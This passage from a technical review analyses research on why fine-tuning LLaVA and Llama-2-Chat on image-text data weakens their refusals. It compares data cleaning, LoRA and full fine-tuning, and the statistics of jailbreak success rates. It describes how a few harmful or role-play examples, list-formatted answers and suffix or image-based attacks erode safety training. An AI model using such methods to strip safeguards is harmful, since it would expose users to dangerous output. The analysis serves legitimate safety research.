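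Vicuna had probably already been trained on many of the same ShareGPT conversations. If so, it is less clear why repeating the harmful ones in LLaVA's training would make LLaVA so much less safe than Vicuna.

### Results of retraining

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for full fine-tuning, according to the phrase list. The last column is the share of the lost safety that cleaning recovered:

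(LLaVA − cleaned LLaVA) / (LLaVA − Vicuna)

| Size and test | Vicuna | LLaVA | Cleaned LLaVA | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench plain | 3.28 | 6.45 | 5.77 | 21% |
| 7B, AdvBench with suffix | 69.42 | 78.27 | 73.27 | 56% |
| 7B, XSTest unsafe | 9.50 | 26.50 | 22.50 | 24% |
| 13B, AdvBench plain | 0.38 | 2.12 | 1.73 | 22% |
| 13B, AdvBench with suffix | 49.81 | 74.23 | 63.46 | 44% |
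| 13B, XSTest unsafe | 5.50 | 10.00 | 6.50 | 78% |

Some of these shares are based on very few answers. The highest, 78 per cent, comes from a drop of seven answers, from 20 to 13, compared with 11 for Vicuna. On plain AdvBench, cleaning the data prevented three or four successful attacks on the smaller model and two on the larger one.

The cleaned models also refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts, with the rate rising from 8.8 to about 17 per cent in the smaller model and from 14.8 to 16.8 per cent in the larger one. Both remained below Vicuna's rate of about 25 per cent. The discrimination measure d′ fell from 1.98 to 1.71 for the smaller model and rose from 2.33 to 2.48 for the larger one, so there is no consistent sign that cleaning helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cleaning seems to have made the smaller model more cautious in general.

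### How far the results support a partial recovery

Zong and colleagues conclude that removing harmful data improves safety but does not restore it to Vicuna's level. Results on two tests support the second half of this conclusion well. The cleaned 7B model answered 45 unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 19 for Vicuna, and the cleaned 13B model complied with 330 suffix attacks, compared with 259 for Vicuna. Both gaps are well over three standard errors. On the other four tests, the remaining gap is two standard errors or less.

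The evidence that cleaning helped at all is weaker. Only one of the six improvements, for the 13B model on suffix attacks, is clearly too large to come from the choice of prompts. Zong and colleagues trained each version only once, so even that improvement might come from random variation between training runs. Two runs on identical data produce different models if the samples are shuffled differently.

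These experiments include no published estimate of how much LLaVA's results vary between runs, but He, Xia and Henderson (2024) give one for a text model in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat five times on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, changing only the random seed. The attack success rate on AdvBench, scored with a phrase list, averaged 43.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Two such runs would differ by about 10 points on average, nearly as much as the largest improvement in the LLaVA table. Rates close to zero vary less.

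The cleaned models' MMLU scores also suggest some variation between runs. Both models scored about 1.2 points higher than the original LLaVA models, although sexual role play and insults have little to do with exam knowledge. A better experiment would have included a control model trained without 247 randomly chosen samples. If its refusals had changed as much as the cleaned models' did, the harmful content could not be the reason.

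However, every phrase-list result in the table improved, and so did every result for the LoRA versions that Zong and colleagues retrained on the cleaned data. These results come from four pairs of training runs, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. If cleaning had no effect, all four pairs would show an improvement by chance about one time in 16. Cleaning probably did help, but the exact shares of recovered safety are unreliable.

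Llama-Guard's labels for the same models make the picture less tidy. The table shows the rates before and after cleaning.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 6.92 → 9.42 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| AdvBench with suffix | 81.15 → 78.08 | 82.14 → 70.15 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 11.00 → 8.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FigStep | 88.80 → 72.60 | 88.14 → 73.28 |

On plain AdvBench, the smaller model did worse after retraining on the cleaned data, with 49 unsafe answers instead of 36. Only 30 of the retrained model's answers contained no refusal phrase from the list, so at least 19 of the 49 contained one. Some of these may be proper refusals that Llama-Guard mislabelled, as it seems to have done with Llama-2-Chat, and others may give real help after an apology. The increase is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

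The improvement on FigStep is much larger: the smaller model gave 81 fewer unsafe answers out of 500, and the larger one gave 74 fewer. The choice of questions can't explain a change of that size, and it appears in both models. It is unclear why removing a few hundred samples, at least some of them plain text, would matter most for questions typed into images. The models may have learned to refuse more often, or they may have filled in the lists with vaguer, harmless content. Phrase-list results for the cleaned models on FigStep could help distinguish between these explanations. The cleaned models still gave unsafe answers to nearly three quarters of the questions.

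Using Llama-Guard as both filter and judge could also make cleaning look more effective than it is. If Llama-Guard misses some type of harm, samples of that type stay in the training data, and it also misses that type of harm in the model's answers.

### How few harmful examples can remove refusals

Experiments on text models show that a small amount of harmful data can do a lot of damage, at least when the model trains on nothing else. This makes it more plausible that harmful samples could affect a model's refusals even when they are only one in 2,700.

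Qi and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions, covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the team calculated the share that scored 5. They ran the same test after fine-tuning the model on two ordinary instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, and on LLaVA-Instruct.

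| Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 50 harmful examples | 0.3 | 80.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The rates before training differ slightly because the team used a different system prompt for each dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, went from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent after ten harmful examples. The training examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had learned to comply in general rather than just repeating memorised answers. Qi and colleagues infer that the original safety training had changed the models only superficially.

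Ten examples that trained Llama-2-Chat to play an obedient character, with no toxic content, raised its rate of harmful responses from 0 to as much as 72.1 per cent. Neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged these examples. The jailbreak conversations in LLaVA's data also include role play. A conversation in which a model agrees to play an obedient character could weaken refusals on many subjects, including ones the conversation doesn't mention.

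Qi and colleagues trained their models on harmful examples alone, repeating each one five times, whereas LLaVA was trained on each flagged sample once, among thousands of others. Other data can also counteract harmful examples. When the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals along with 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate was 23.0 per cent instead of 91.8. LLaVA's data contain few refusals beyond any that ChatGPT gave in the ShareGPT conversations, so most of the other samples would dilute the harmful ones without counteracting them. The experiments therefore show that 247 samples could matter, but they don't give a usable estimate of how much.

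Image-text training can evidently weaken refusals even without jailbreaks from ShareGPT. LLaVA-Instruct contains no ShareGPT conversations, yet training on it raised the rate to 18.8 per cent, slightly more than Alpaca did. Qi and colleagues treat the dataset as harmless, although they did not remove every sample that a classifier might flag. Lee and colleagues filtered LLaVA's data for both unsafe text and unsafe images and still found a large loss of safety in Llama-2-Chat.

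### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

He and colleagues investigated which harmless examples most weaken a model's safety training. They took Alpaca and Dolly, removed entries that contain harmful keywords or teach refusal, and looked for the remaining examples most similar to harmful ones in how the model processes them.

One of their methods compares gradients. The gradient g(z) of a training example z describes how the model's error on z changes with each weight, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, a step on example z reduces the error on another example z′ by

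η g(z) · g(z′)

where η is the learning rate. If z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer, a positive value means that training on z also makes this harmful answer more likely, even if z is about cooking. He and colleagues gave each example the score

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. The second term turned out to be essential. Without it, the 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores damaged safety about as much as the 100 with the highest. Their other method compares the model's internal representations of the examples at the last token.

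Llama-2-Chat was fine-tuned on sets of 100 examples and tested on AdvBench. GPT-3.5 scored the answers for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got the highest score. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training data | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 13.0 (8.6) |
| 100 closest to harmful examples, by representation | 71.0 (2.0) |
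| 100 closest to harmful examples, by gradient | 66.5 (5.5) |
| 100 furthest from harmful examples, by gradient | 3.8 (1.3) |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 65.8 (3.0) |
| All of Alpaca | 34.6 (9.2) |

The selected examples did about as much damage as explicitly harmful ones. They also made other models less safe, including Llama 3, whose rate was 57.0 per cent after training on them and 25.9 per cent after training on random examples. Training on all of Alpaca did only about half as much damage as training on the worst 100 examples alone, which suggests that the rest of the data dilutes their effect. LLaVA's much larger training set probably dilutes the effect of its harmful samples too.

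Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers of the 100 random examples as lists, keeping the subject matter the same. The attack success rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent. The rate was 56.3 per cent with 100 randomly chosen mathematics questions. He and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, learning to begin with "1." could bypass a refusal in the same way as suffix injection.

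In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the internal activations of a Llama 3 model. They averaged the activations over answers that complied with harmful requests and subtracted the average over refusals, which gave a direction that represents compliance. They found a second direction, for how harmful a request appears to the model, by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the model strongly towards compliance but hardly changed its position on the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separated in its activations. This agrees with the nearly equal d′ values of LLaVA and Vicuna on XSTest. But the separation shows only that the network contains the information, and the model may not use it when it answers.

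If training makes a model more compliant in general, a filter for harmful content will miss most of the cause. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested this on Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 text examples. They made two versions of the collection, each with a fifth of the examples (about 188,000) removed. For one version, they removed the examples whose content a language-model judge rated worst. For the other, they removed the examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. They trained three small models on each version, with three random seeds, and attacked them with suffixes optimised to make each model comply. The table gives the average attack success rates in per cent.

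| Model | All data | Filtered by content | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

Filtering by content made almost no difference, perhaps because Tulu 3 had little harmful text to remove. Reddy and colleagues describe the dataset as very clean, and their judge also marked examples down for mild faults such as financial advice without a disclaimer. ShareGPT contains real jailbreaks, so a content filter has more to find there, which may explain why Zong and colleagues found an improvement after removing just 247 samples. Filtering by gradient worked better than filtering by content, but most of the successful attacks still worked.

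These studies differ on which harmless examples weaken safety most. Reddy and colleagues noticed that their gradient filter tended to remove direct answers, such as those to simple coding tasks and plain arithmetic, and they suggest that such examples may teach the model to comply immediately. They stress that this is only a pattern in what the filter removed. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with longer answers were more likely to weaken safety.

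All three selection studies used text-only data, so it is uncertain whether their results apply to LLaVA. If direct answers are the problem, LLaVA's data contain many of them, because nearly half of the samples are short-answer or multiple-choice questions. Llama-Guard is unlikely to flag such samples, because a question about the colour of a bus, for example, is harmless. Retraining LLaVA over several seeds with fuller answers to the same questions would test whether the short answers contribute to the loss of safety training.

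## LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same LLaVA data

The LLaVA team released two versions of LLaVA-1.5 at each size, one made with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Both start from the same Vicuna model and use the same 665,000 samples. Zong and colleagues found that the LoRA versions answered more harmful requests. They note that this may seem surprising, because LoRA changes fewer parameters and one might expect it to erase less safety training.

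The finding matters most to developers with limited hardware. The *LLaVA* code's documentation recommends LoRA to anyone without enough memory for full fine-tuning, and reports that eight RTX 3090 gaming cards are then enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model. If LoRA does weaken refusals more, developers who choose it to save money also get a less safe model.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, according to the phrase list.

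| Size and test | Vicuna | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench plain | 3.28 | 6.45 | 10.62 |
| 7B, AdvBench with suffix | 69.42 | 78.27 | 82.31 |
| 7B, XSTest unsafe | 9.50 | 26.50 | 31.00 |
| 13B, AdvBench plain | 0.38 | 2.12 | 4.42 |
| 13B, AdvBench with suffix | 49.81 | 74.23 | 82.69 |
| 13B, XSTest unsafe | 5.50 | 10.00 | 14.50 |

LoRA has the higher rate in all six rows. The increase over Vicuna's rate is 1.3 to 2.3 times as large with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

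The LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions are about equally good at the tasks they were trained for, so neither seems to have learned noticeably more about images than the other. *Model Zoo*, the LLaVA team's list of released models, gives their scores on 12 vision benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the LoRA version scored higher on eight, lower on three and the same on one. At 13 billion, each version scored higher on five, and they tied on two.

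LoRA didn't reduce LLaVA's general forgetting either, although it trained about 5 per cent as many backbone weights as full fine-tuning. On MMLU, which tests knowledge with exam questions, the LoRA versions scored 37.52 and 43.54 per cent, 11 points below Vicuna at each size and within about a point of the fully fine-tuned models.

The XSTest results hint that the LoRA models are worse than the fully fine-tuned ones at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The smaller LoRA model answered 62 of the 200 unsafe prompts, compared with 53 for the fully fine-tuned one, but only 220 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 228. A model that was simply more willing to answer would have answered more of both. The discrimination measure d′ is 1.67 for the smaller LoRA model and 1.98 for the fully fine-tuned one. For the larger pair, it is 2.14 with LoRA and 2.33 with full fine-tuning. With so few prompts,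 these differences could easily be due to chance.

### How large the differences are compared with chance

A standard way to compare two rates is to divide the difference between them by its standard error. If two models each receive n requests and answer the shares p₁ and p₂, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the average of the two shares. If the models really had the same rate, z would exceed 2 in either direction only about one time in 20.

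On plain AdvBench, the fully fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model answered 11 of 520 requests and the LoRA version answered 23. The difference is 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1 (z ≈ 2.1). The table gives the result for each test.

| Size and test | Answered, full | Answered, LoRA | Requests | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench plain | about 34 | about 55 | 520 | 2.4 |
| 7B, AdvBench with suffix | 407 | 428 | 520 | 1.6 |
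| 7B, XSTest unsafe | 53 | 62 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 13B, AdvBench plain | 11 | 23 | 520 | 2.1 |
| 13B, AdvBench with suffix | 386 | 430 | 520 | 3.3 |
| 13B, XSTest unsafe | 20 | 29 | 200 | 1.4 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming 520 AdvBench requests instead of the stated 500. The two 7B figures for plain AdvBench don't fit either total exactly, so those counts are approximate.

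Three of the six differences exceed the usual threshold of about 2, but only the difference for the suffix attack on the larger model exceeds it comfortably. Neither XSTest difference exceeds it. A gap of 4.5 points on 200 prompts is only nine answers.

This test treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models received the same requests. Comparing them request by request would be more accurate. If b requests got an answer only from the LoRA model and c only from the other one, the test is

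z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

On plain AdvBench, the larger LoRA model answered 12 more requests than the larger fully fine-tuned model (b − c = 12). The value of z would be 3.5 if the LoRA model answered all 11 requests that the fully fine-tuned model did, and 2.1 if the two had no answered requests in common. The published totals do not show the overlap, but models trained on the same data probably fail on many of the same requests, so the values in the table may understate the evidence somewhat.

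Both tests account for variation in the choice of requests but not for variation between training runs, which may be the larger problem. The LLaVA team published one LoRA model and one fully fine-tuned model of each size, so all six rows depend on two pairs of training runs. The three rows at each size are not independent confirmations, because the same two models produced all the answers. If the method made no difference, LoRA would still come out worse at both sizes about one time in four.

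Random variation between runs could plausibly produce the largest gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the LLaVA results, which is 8.5 points. He and colleagues found a standard deviation of about that size between runs of Llama-2-Chat on Alpaca, though LLaVA's longer training may make its results more or less stable than those of a text model.

More runs would settle the question with a moderate amount of compute. According to the LLaVA documentation, full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 10 hours on eight A100 processors, so five runs would take about two days. Other tests of LLaVA-1.5 can't answer the question because Li et al. and Pantazopoulos et al. compared Vicuna only with fully fine-tuned versions.

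### Llama-Guard's results and the reversal on images

Zong and colleagues also scored the answers with Llama-Guard. The next table gives the percentage it labelled unsafe. A negative z means the LoRA version did better.

| Size and test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench plain | 6.92 | 12.40 | 3.0 |
| 7B, AdvBench with suffix | 81.15 | 85.64 | 1.9 |
| 7B, XSTest unsafe | 11.00 | 15.00 | 1.2 |
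| 7B, FigStep | 88.80 | 83.51 | −2.4 |
| 13B, AdvBench plain | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 13B, AdvBench with suffix | 82.14 | 85.60 | 1.5 |
| 13B, XSTest unsafe | 1.00 | 6.00 | 2.7 |
| 13B, FigStep | 88.14 | 87.23 | −0.4 |

The LoRA version is again worse in every case on the text tests. The phrase list alone is therefore unlikely to have created the difference, for instance by missing refusals that LoRA models word unusually.

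But the two judges give different results about where the gap is. The phrase list shows the clearest gap in the suffix attack on the larger model, at 8.5 points. Llama-Guard puts that gap at 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. On XSTest, Llama-Guard shows the larger difference, with 12 unsafe answers from the larger LoRA model and 2 from the fully fine-tuned one, while the phrase list shows a relative difference of less than half. Only the gap between the smaller models on plain AdvBench is clear under both judges.

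In the plain AdvBench results, the percentages for full fine-tuning match whole numbers of answers out of 520 and those for LoRA match whole numbers out of 500, so Llama-Guard may have scored slightly different sets of answers for the two methods. The difference is too small to remove the gap for the smaller models. Even if all 36 unsafe answers from the fully fine-tuned version belonged to the same 500 requests, its rate would be 7.2 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for LoRA.

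Zong and colleagues report results for both original versions on only one test with images, FigStep. LoRA did slightly better on it. The difference is 5.3 points at 7 billion parameters and a negligible fraction of a point at 13 billion.

*Model Zoo* gives both versions the same score, 58.2 per cent, on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. This doesn't support the explanation that the smaller LoRA model was worse at reading the harmful questions in the images. The LoRA model may instead have filled in the lists with less detailed content, which Llama-Guard would be more likely to classify as safe. Its answers may have been somewhat poorer in general, since it won 56.0 per cent of the comparisons on AlpacaEval, the test of everyday instructions, while the fully fine-tuned model won 61.5 per cent. This is a guess, because confirming it would require the answers themselves.

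The choice of judge matters even more for harmful questions with images than for text. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data* tests the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful questions with images, and reports an attack success rate of 96.37 per cent with a phrase list as judge and 33.92 per cent with Llama-Guard-3. Llama-Guard-3 recognised harmful answers on subjects such as illegal activity and hate speech, but failed on subjects such as financial and health advice. Zong and colleagues report no phrase-list result for the original LoRA versions on FigStep, which also covers financial advice, so a different judge could remove or reverse LoRA's 5-point advantage.

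The results suggest that LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning on harmful text requests, but they give no good evidence of a difference on harmful questions in images. Both versions gave unsafe answers to more than 80 per cent of the FigStep questions, which left little room for one to be much worse than the other.

### Does LoRA learn more from a few harmful samples?

Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from a small dataset than full fine-tuning does. If so, the LoRA versions could have learned the harmful samples in LLaVA's data more easily and lost more of Vicuna's safety training.

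If this explanation is right, removing the harmful samples should help LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Zong and colleagues retrained both kinds of model without the 247 samples that Llama-Guard had flagged. The table shows the attack success rates of the retrained models, measured with the phrase list. The last two columns give the LoRA rate minus the full fine-tuning rate, in percentage points.

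| Size and test | Full, cleaned | LoRA, cleaned | Difference before cleaning | Difference after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AdvBench plain | 5.77 | 5.96 | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| 7B, AdvBench with suffix | 73.27 | 75.96 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| 7B, XSTest unsafe | 22.50 | 21.50 | +4.5 | −1.0 |
| 13B, AdvBench plain | 1.73 | 0.96 | +2.3 | −0.8 |
| 13B, AdvBench with suffix | 63.46 | 63.27 | +8.5 | −0.2 |
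| 13B, XSTest unsafe | 6.50 | 10.50 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

After the data is cleaned, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning mostly closes. Zong and colleagues conclude that the two methods now perform similarly, and that this confirms their explanation. The exception is XSTest at 13 billion parameters, where LoRA is still 4 points worse (21 answers compared with 13). That difference could be due to chance, as could the 4.5-point difference before cleaning. Llama-Guard's labels show no such gap between the models trained on cleaned data, with one answer from the LoRA version labelled unsafe and two from the fully fine-tuned one.

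Cleaning lowered the LoRA rate by more than the full fine-tuning rate on all six tests, as the explanation predicts. The difference was largest for the suffix attack on the 13-billion-parameter models, where the LoRA model answered 101 fewer requests after cleaning and the fully fine-tuned model answered 56 fewer. Each of these comparisons uses four sets of answers, so it is less certain than a simple difference between two models. The extra improvement with LoRA is a little over two standard errors for the 13-billion-parameter models on AdvBench, both with and without the suffix, and less than two on the other four tests.

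Llama-Guard's results for the cleaned models are harder to explain this way. On the suffix attack at 7 billion parameters, it labelled 65.28 per cent of the LoRA model's answers unsafe, compared with 78.08 per cent of the fully fine-tuned model's. LoRA's 12.8-point advantage is larger than any of the original gaps on text. Measured by the phrase list, however, LoRA did 2.7 points worse on the same test. Llama-Guard must have labelled many of the LoRA model's answers safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, perhaps because they were vague or off the subject.

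If the small-sample explanation were complete, cleaning should have made the two methods about equally safe, but LoRA became much safer than full fine-tuning. A shift this large in a single pair of models more likely reflects random differences between runs, or a change in answer style that affected the judge. Either could also have caused some of the original gap.

Differences in training setup could also explain the result of the retraining experiment. Zong and colleagues took the original models from the LLaVA team's official releases and trained only the models for the cleaned data themselves. Their paper gives the settings for the later safety-tuning runs but not for these models. If their software or settings differed from the LLaVA team's, that could have changed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, whether or not the harmful samples were removed. Retraining with both methods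 on the uncleaned data would have ruled this out.

The gap could also have shrunk by chance. If the two methods are equally safe on average, but the LLaVA team's LoRA runs happened to produce unusually unsafe models, new runs would probably come out closer to the average whatever data they used. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The released *VLGuard* collection has one cleaned model for each method and size, so there are no repeated runs to check against.

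The explanation's reasoning also has a weak point. A method that learns well from a few hundred examples on their own may not be better at learning from a few hundred scattered among the 665,000 others in LLaVA's dataset. LoRA could even be worse at this, because it trains fewer weights and might use its limited capacity on the patterns that most of the data share.

If LoRA learns more from rare samples in general, it should also learn more from a small number of refusals mixed into the data. Zong and colleagues later added about 3,000 safety examples to LLaVA's training set, and LoRA did not produce more refusals than full fine-tuning. This result does not support the idea that LoRA is especially sensitive to rare samples, but the evidence is indirect, since refusals may be easier to learn than harmful compliance, and both methods learned them well.

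### The difference in learning rate

LoRA and full fine-tuning also differed in their training settings. The most important one is the learning rate.

The LLaVA documentation gives a learning rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. It refers LoRA users to a separate training script, whose rate was most likely 0.0002, ten times as high. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data* uses 0.0002 for LoRA on LLaVA-1.5, with a rank of 128 and an α of 256, and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. It describes its settings as intended to match the official ones. Zong and colleagues also used 0.0002 for LoRA when they later trained LLaVA on safety data.

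The size of the released LoRA file supports the rank. LLaVA's first author published the smaller model's adapters as *llava-v1.5-7b-lora*, in a file of 640 megabytes. At two bytes per number, that is 320 million trained weights. Each of the 32 layers in Vicuna has four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three that connect a width of 4,096 to one of 11,008. Rank-128 adapters on all of these contain

32 × 128 × (4 × 8,192 + 3 × 15,104) ≈ 320 million weights,

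which matches the file. This is nearly ten times as many as in MiniGPT-v2's adapters, and a large number for LoRA, so LLaVA's results may not apply to the much smaller adapters that many developers use.

A higher learning rate could make the LoRA versions less safe even if the low-rank form of the change had no effect. Larger updates can move the model further from Vicuna over the 5,200 training steps, and so further from the behaviour that Vicuna's developers taught it. They also give each sample more influence, which matters a great deal because LLaVA was trained on each flagged sample only once. With a high rate, a single jailbreak conversation could weaken refusals more, and removing it would then help more.

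Like Zong and colleagues' explanation, the second effect implies that LoRA should benefit more from cleaning. The retraining results therefore can't show whether LoRA itself is more sensitive to harmful samples or whether the higher learning rate made it so.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that LoRA moved the model further from Vicuna in every respect. If it had, it should have lost more exam knowledge, but MMLU scores fell by about the same amount with both methods. LoRA should also have stayed less safe than full fine-tuning after cleaning, since nearly all of the data remained, but most of the gap disappeared when measured by the phrase list. This argument assumes that Zong and colleagues trained the cleaned models at the official learning rates.

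Using the same learning rate for both methods would not make the comparison fair, because the rate applies to different quantities. In full fine-tuning it controls the change in the weight matrix W, while in LoRA it controls the changes in the low-rank matrices A and B, and W changes only through their product, multiplied by α/r.

Models like LLaVA usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the first update moves each trained weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00002, each entry of W changes by about 0.00002.

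With LoRA, B starts at zero, and the first update changes each of its entries by about 0.0002. Each entry of BA is a sum of 128 products, one for each rank. In the usual software, the random starting numbers in A have a typical size of 0.009 for a matrix 4,096 wide. The products have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of 128 instead of with 128. The typical change in an entry of W is therefore

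(α/r) × √128 × 0.009 × 0.0002 = 2 × 11.3 × 0.009 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.00004.

This is about twice the change from full fine-tuning, even though the learning rate is ten times as high. At the same rate of 0.00002, LoRA's first change would be only about a fifth of full fine-tuning's, and it might learn the image tasks poorly. The ratio will change during training because the effect of later updates depends on how A and B have grown. The calculation also leaves out that LoRA concentrates its change in at most 128 directions. It shows only that raising the learning rate tenfold for LoRA doesn't make the model change ten times as much as it does in full fine-tuning.

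A more useful comparison would train each method at several learning rates, with several random seeds, and plot the attack success rate against the score on vision tasks. Zong and colleagues report no such runs. If LoRA were less safe than full fine-tuning at every level of vision performance, LoRA itself would be a plausible cause. If the two sets of points overlapped, the official LoRA versions would just have been trained at a less safe setting.

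The released models have nearly equal vision scores, so they can be compared at one point on that plot. This comparison is relevant to a developer choosing between LLaVA's two standard recipes, and the LoRA recipe did worse on harmful text. The comparison is much weaker evidence about LoRA in general. A study of Gemma 3 that varies the LoRA rank, and experiments that compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on text-only models, address that broader question more directly.

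## Llama-2-Chat trained on image-text data, unfiltered and filtered

The LLaVA-1.5 models all start from Vicuna, and their training data include jailbreak conversations. Two other experiments started from Llama-2-Chat, which had more safety training than Vicuna, and used data with much less harmful text. They test whether ordinary image-text data weakens refusals at all. Both updated every weight of the backbone, so they offer no evidence about LoRA.

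### Llama-2-Chat after 80,000 ordinary samples

Qi and colleagues connected the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat to a CLIP image encoder and trained it on 80,000 samples from LLaVA-Instruct, half of them conversations about images and half reasoning exercises. They used a learning rate of 0.00002, the same as LLaVA's for full fine-tuning. At 128 samples per update, one pass through the data takes 625 updates, about an eighth as many as in stage 2 of LLaVA-1.5.

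Before the training, none of the model's answers to 330 harmful instructions got GPT-4's top score for harm. Afterwards 62 did (18.8 per cent), and the average score rose from 1.05 to 1.95 on the five-point scale. When the team reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful, GPT-4 agreed well with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement on the exact score, which the 18.8 per cent figure depends on, was weaker, at 0.54.

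Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in both tests, so a difference in prompts cannot explain the rise. However, the trained model also received an image of random noise with every instruction, while Llama-2-Chat, which has no image input, must have received text alone. Because both the weights and the input changed, the image may have contributed to the rise. Li and colleagues found that even a blank image can weaken refusals by itself.

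The team's text-only runs suggest that the noise was not the main cause. The model gave 53 answers with the top score after training on Alpaca and 40 after training on Dolly. These runs used the same learning rate, number of samples per update and judge, with no images in training or testing. The results for LLaVA-Instruct and Alpaca differ by nine answers, which is less than one standard error.

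For all three datasets, refusals were also weaker for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered some subjects less well than others. If so, training on images exposed a weakness that training on ordinary text would also have exposed.

### Results with filtered data

Lee and colleagues tried to rule out harmful samples as the explanation. They ran Llama-Guard-3 on the questions and answers in LLaVA's caption and instruction data, and a classifier for sexual and other unsuitable pictures on the images. They dropped every sample that either flagged, then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat with the two-stage LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

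Lee and colleagues do not report how many samples they removed, but the length of training gives an upper limit. They examined a version of the model saved after 10,000 updates of 64 samples each, or 640,000 samples in total. If they started with the same 665,000 instruction samples as the LLaVA team, they removed at most 25,000, or less than 4 per cent.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with Llama-Guard-3 as judge, except for the row on XSTest.

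| Test | Llama-2-Chat | After image-text training |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench (text) | 6.5 | 26.2 |
| WildJailbreak (text) | 10.9 | 58.1 |
| Average for text | 10.4 | 54.4 |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 68.0 | 19.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench (images) | none | 96.4 |
| SIUO (images) | none | 96.0 |
| FigStep (images) | none | 97.6 |

SorryBench consists mainly of plain harmful requests, while the requests in WildJailbreak are disguised with tactics from real users' jailbreaks. The text average is much closer to the WildJailbreak rate, so WildJailbreak must have seven or eight times the weight of SorryBench. The rise from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent therefore mostly reflects a loss of resistance to jailbreaks. On SorryBench, the rate of unsafe answers quadrupled, but about three quarters of the answers were still safe.

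Over-refusal fell from 170 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts to 49. In describing how they counted refusals, Lee and colleagues mention a keyword search in the main text but GPT-4 in the appendix. The fall is probably large enough to appear with either method.

The model kept its other abilities. Its average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and languages other than English was 51.4 per cent both before and after the training. The largest change was a gain of 2.9 points on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. LLaVA scored 10 to 12 points lower than Vicuna on MMLU, an exam that Lee and colleagues did not use. Their result is a clearer case than LLaVA's of a model losing refusals without a general decline.

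The average attack success rate on the three tests with images was 96.2 per cent. (Averaging the separate rates in the table gives a slightly higher figure.) Llama-2-Chat does not accept images, so this result has no baseline.

Lee and colleagues report an average of 97.3 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 on their three image tests, one of which is MM-SafetyBench. This is also hard to reconcile with *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data*, which reports 33.92 per cent for the same model on MM-SafetyBench with the same judge, Llama-Guard-3. The teams may have given the judge different parts of the conversation to assess, or used different prompts.

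Lee and colleagues also tested the model every 400 updates. Attack success on text increased as training progressed, so the final figure does not just reflect the last few updates. This increase does not help to identify the cause, however. If the data are in random order, any remaining harmful samples, the short answers and everything else that might weaken refusals are spread evenly through training, and each would produce a gradual rise.

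### Is image-text training itself the cause?

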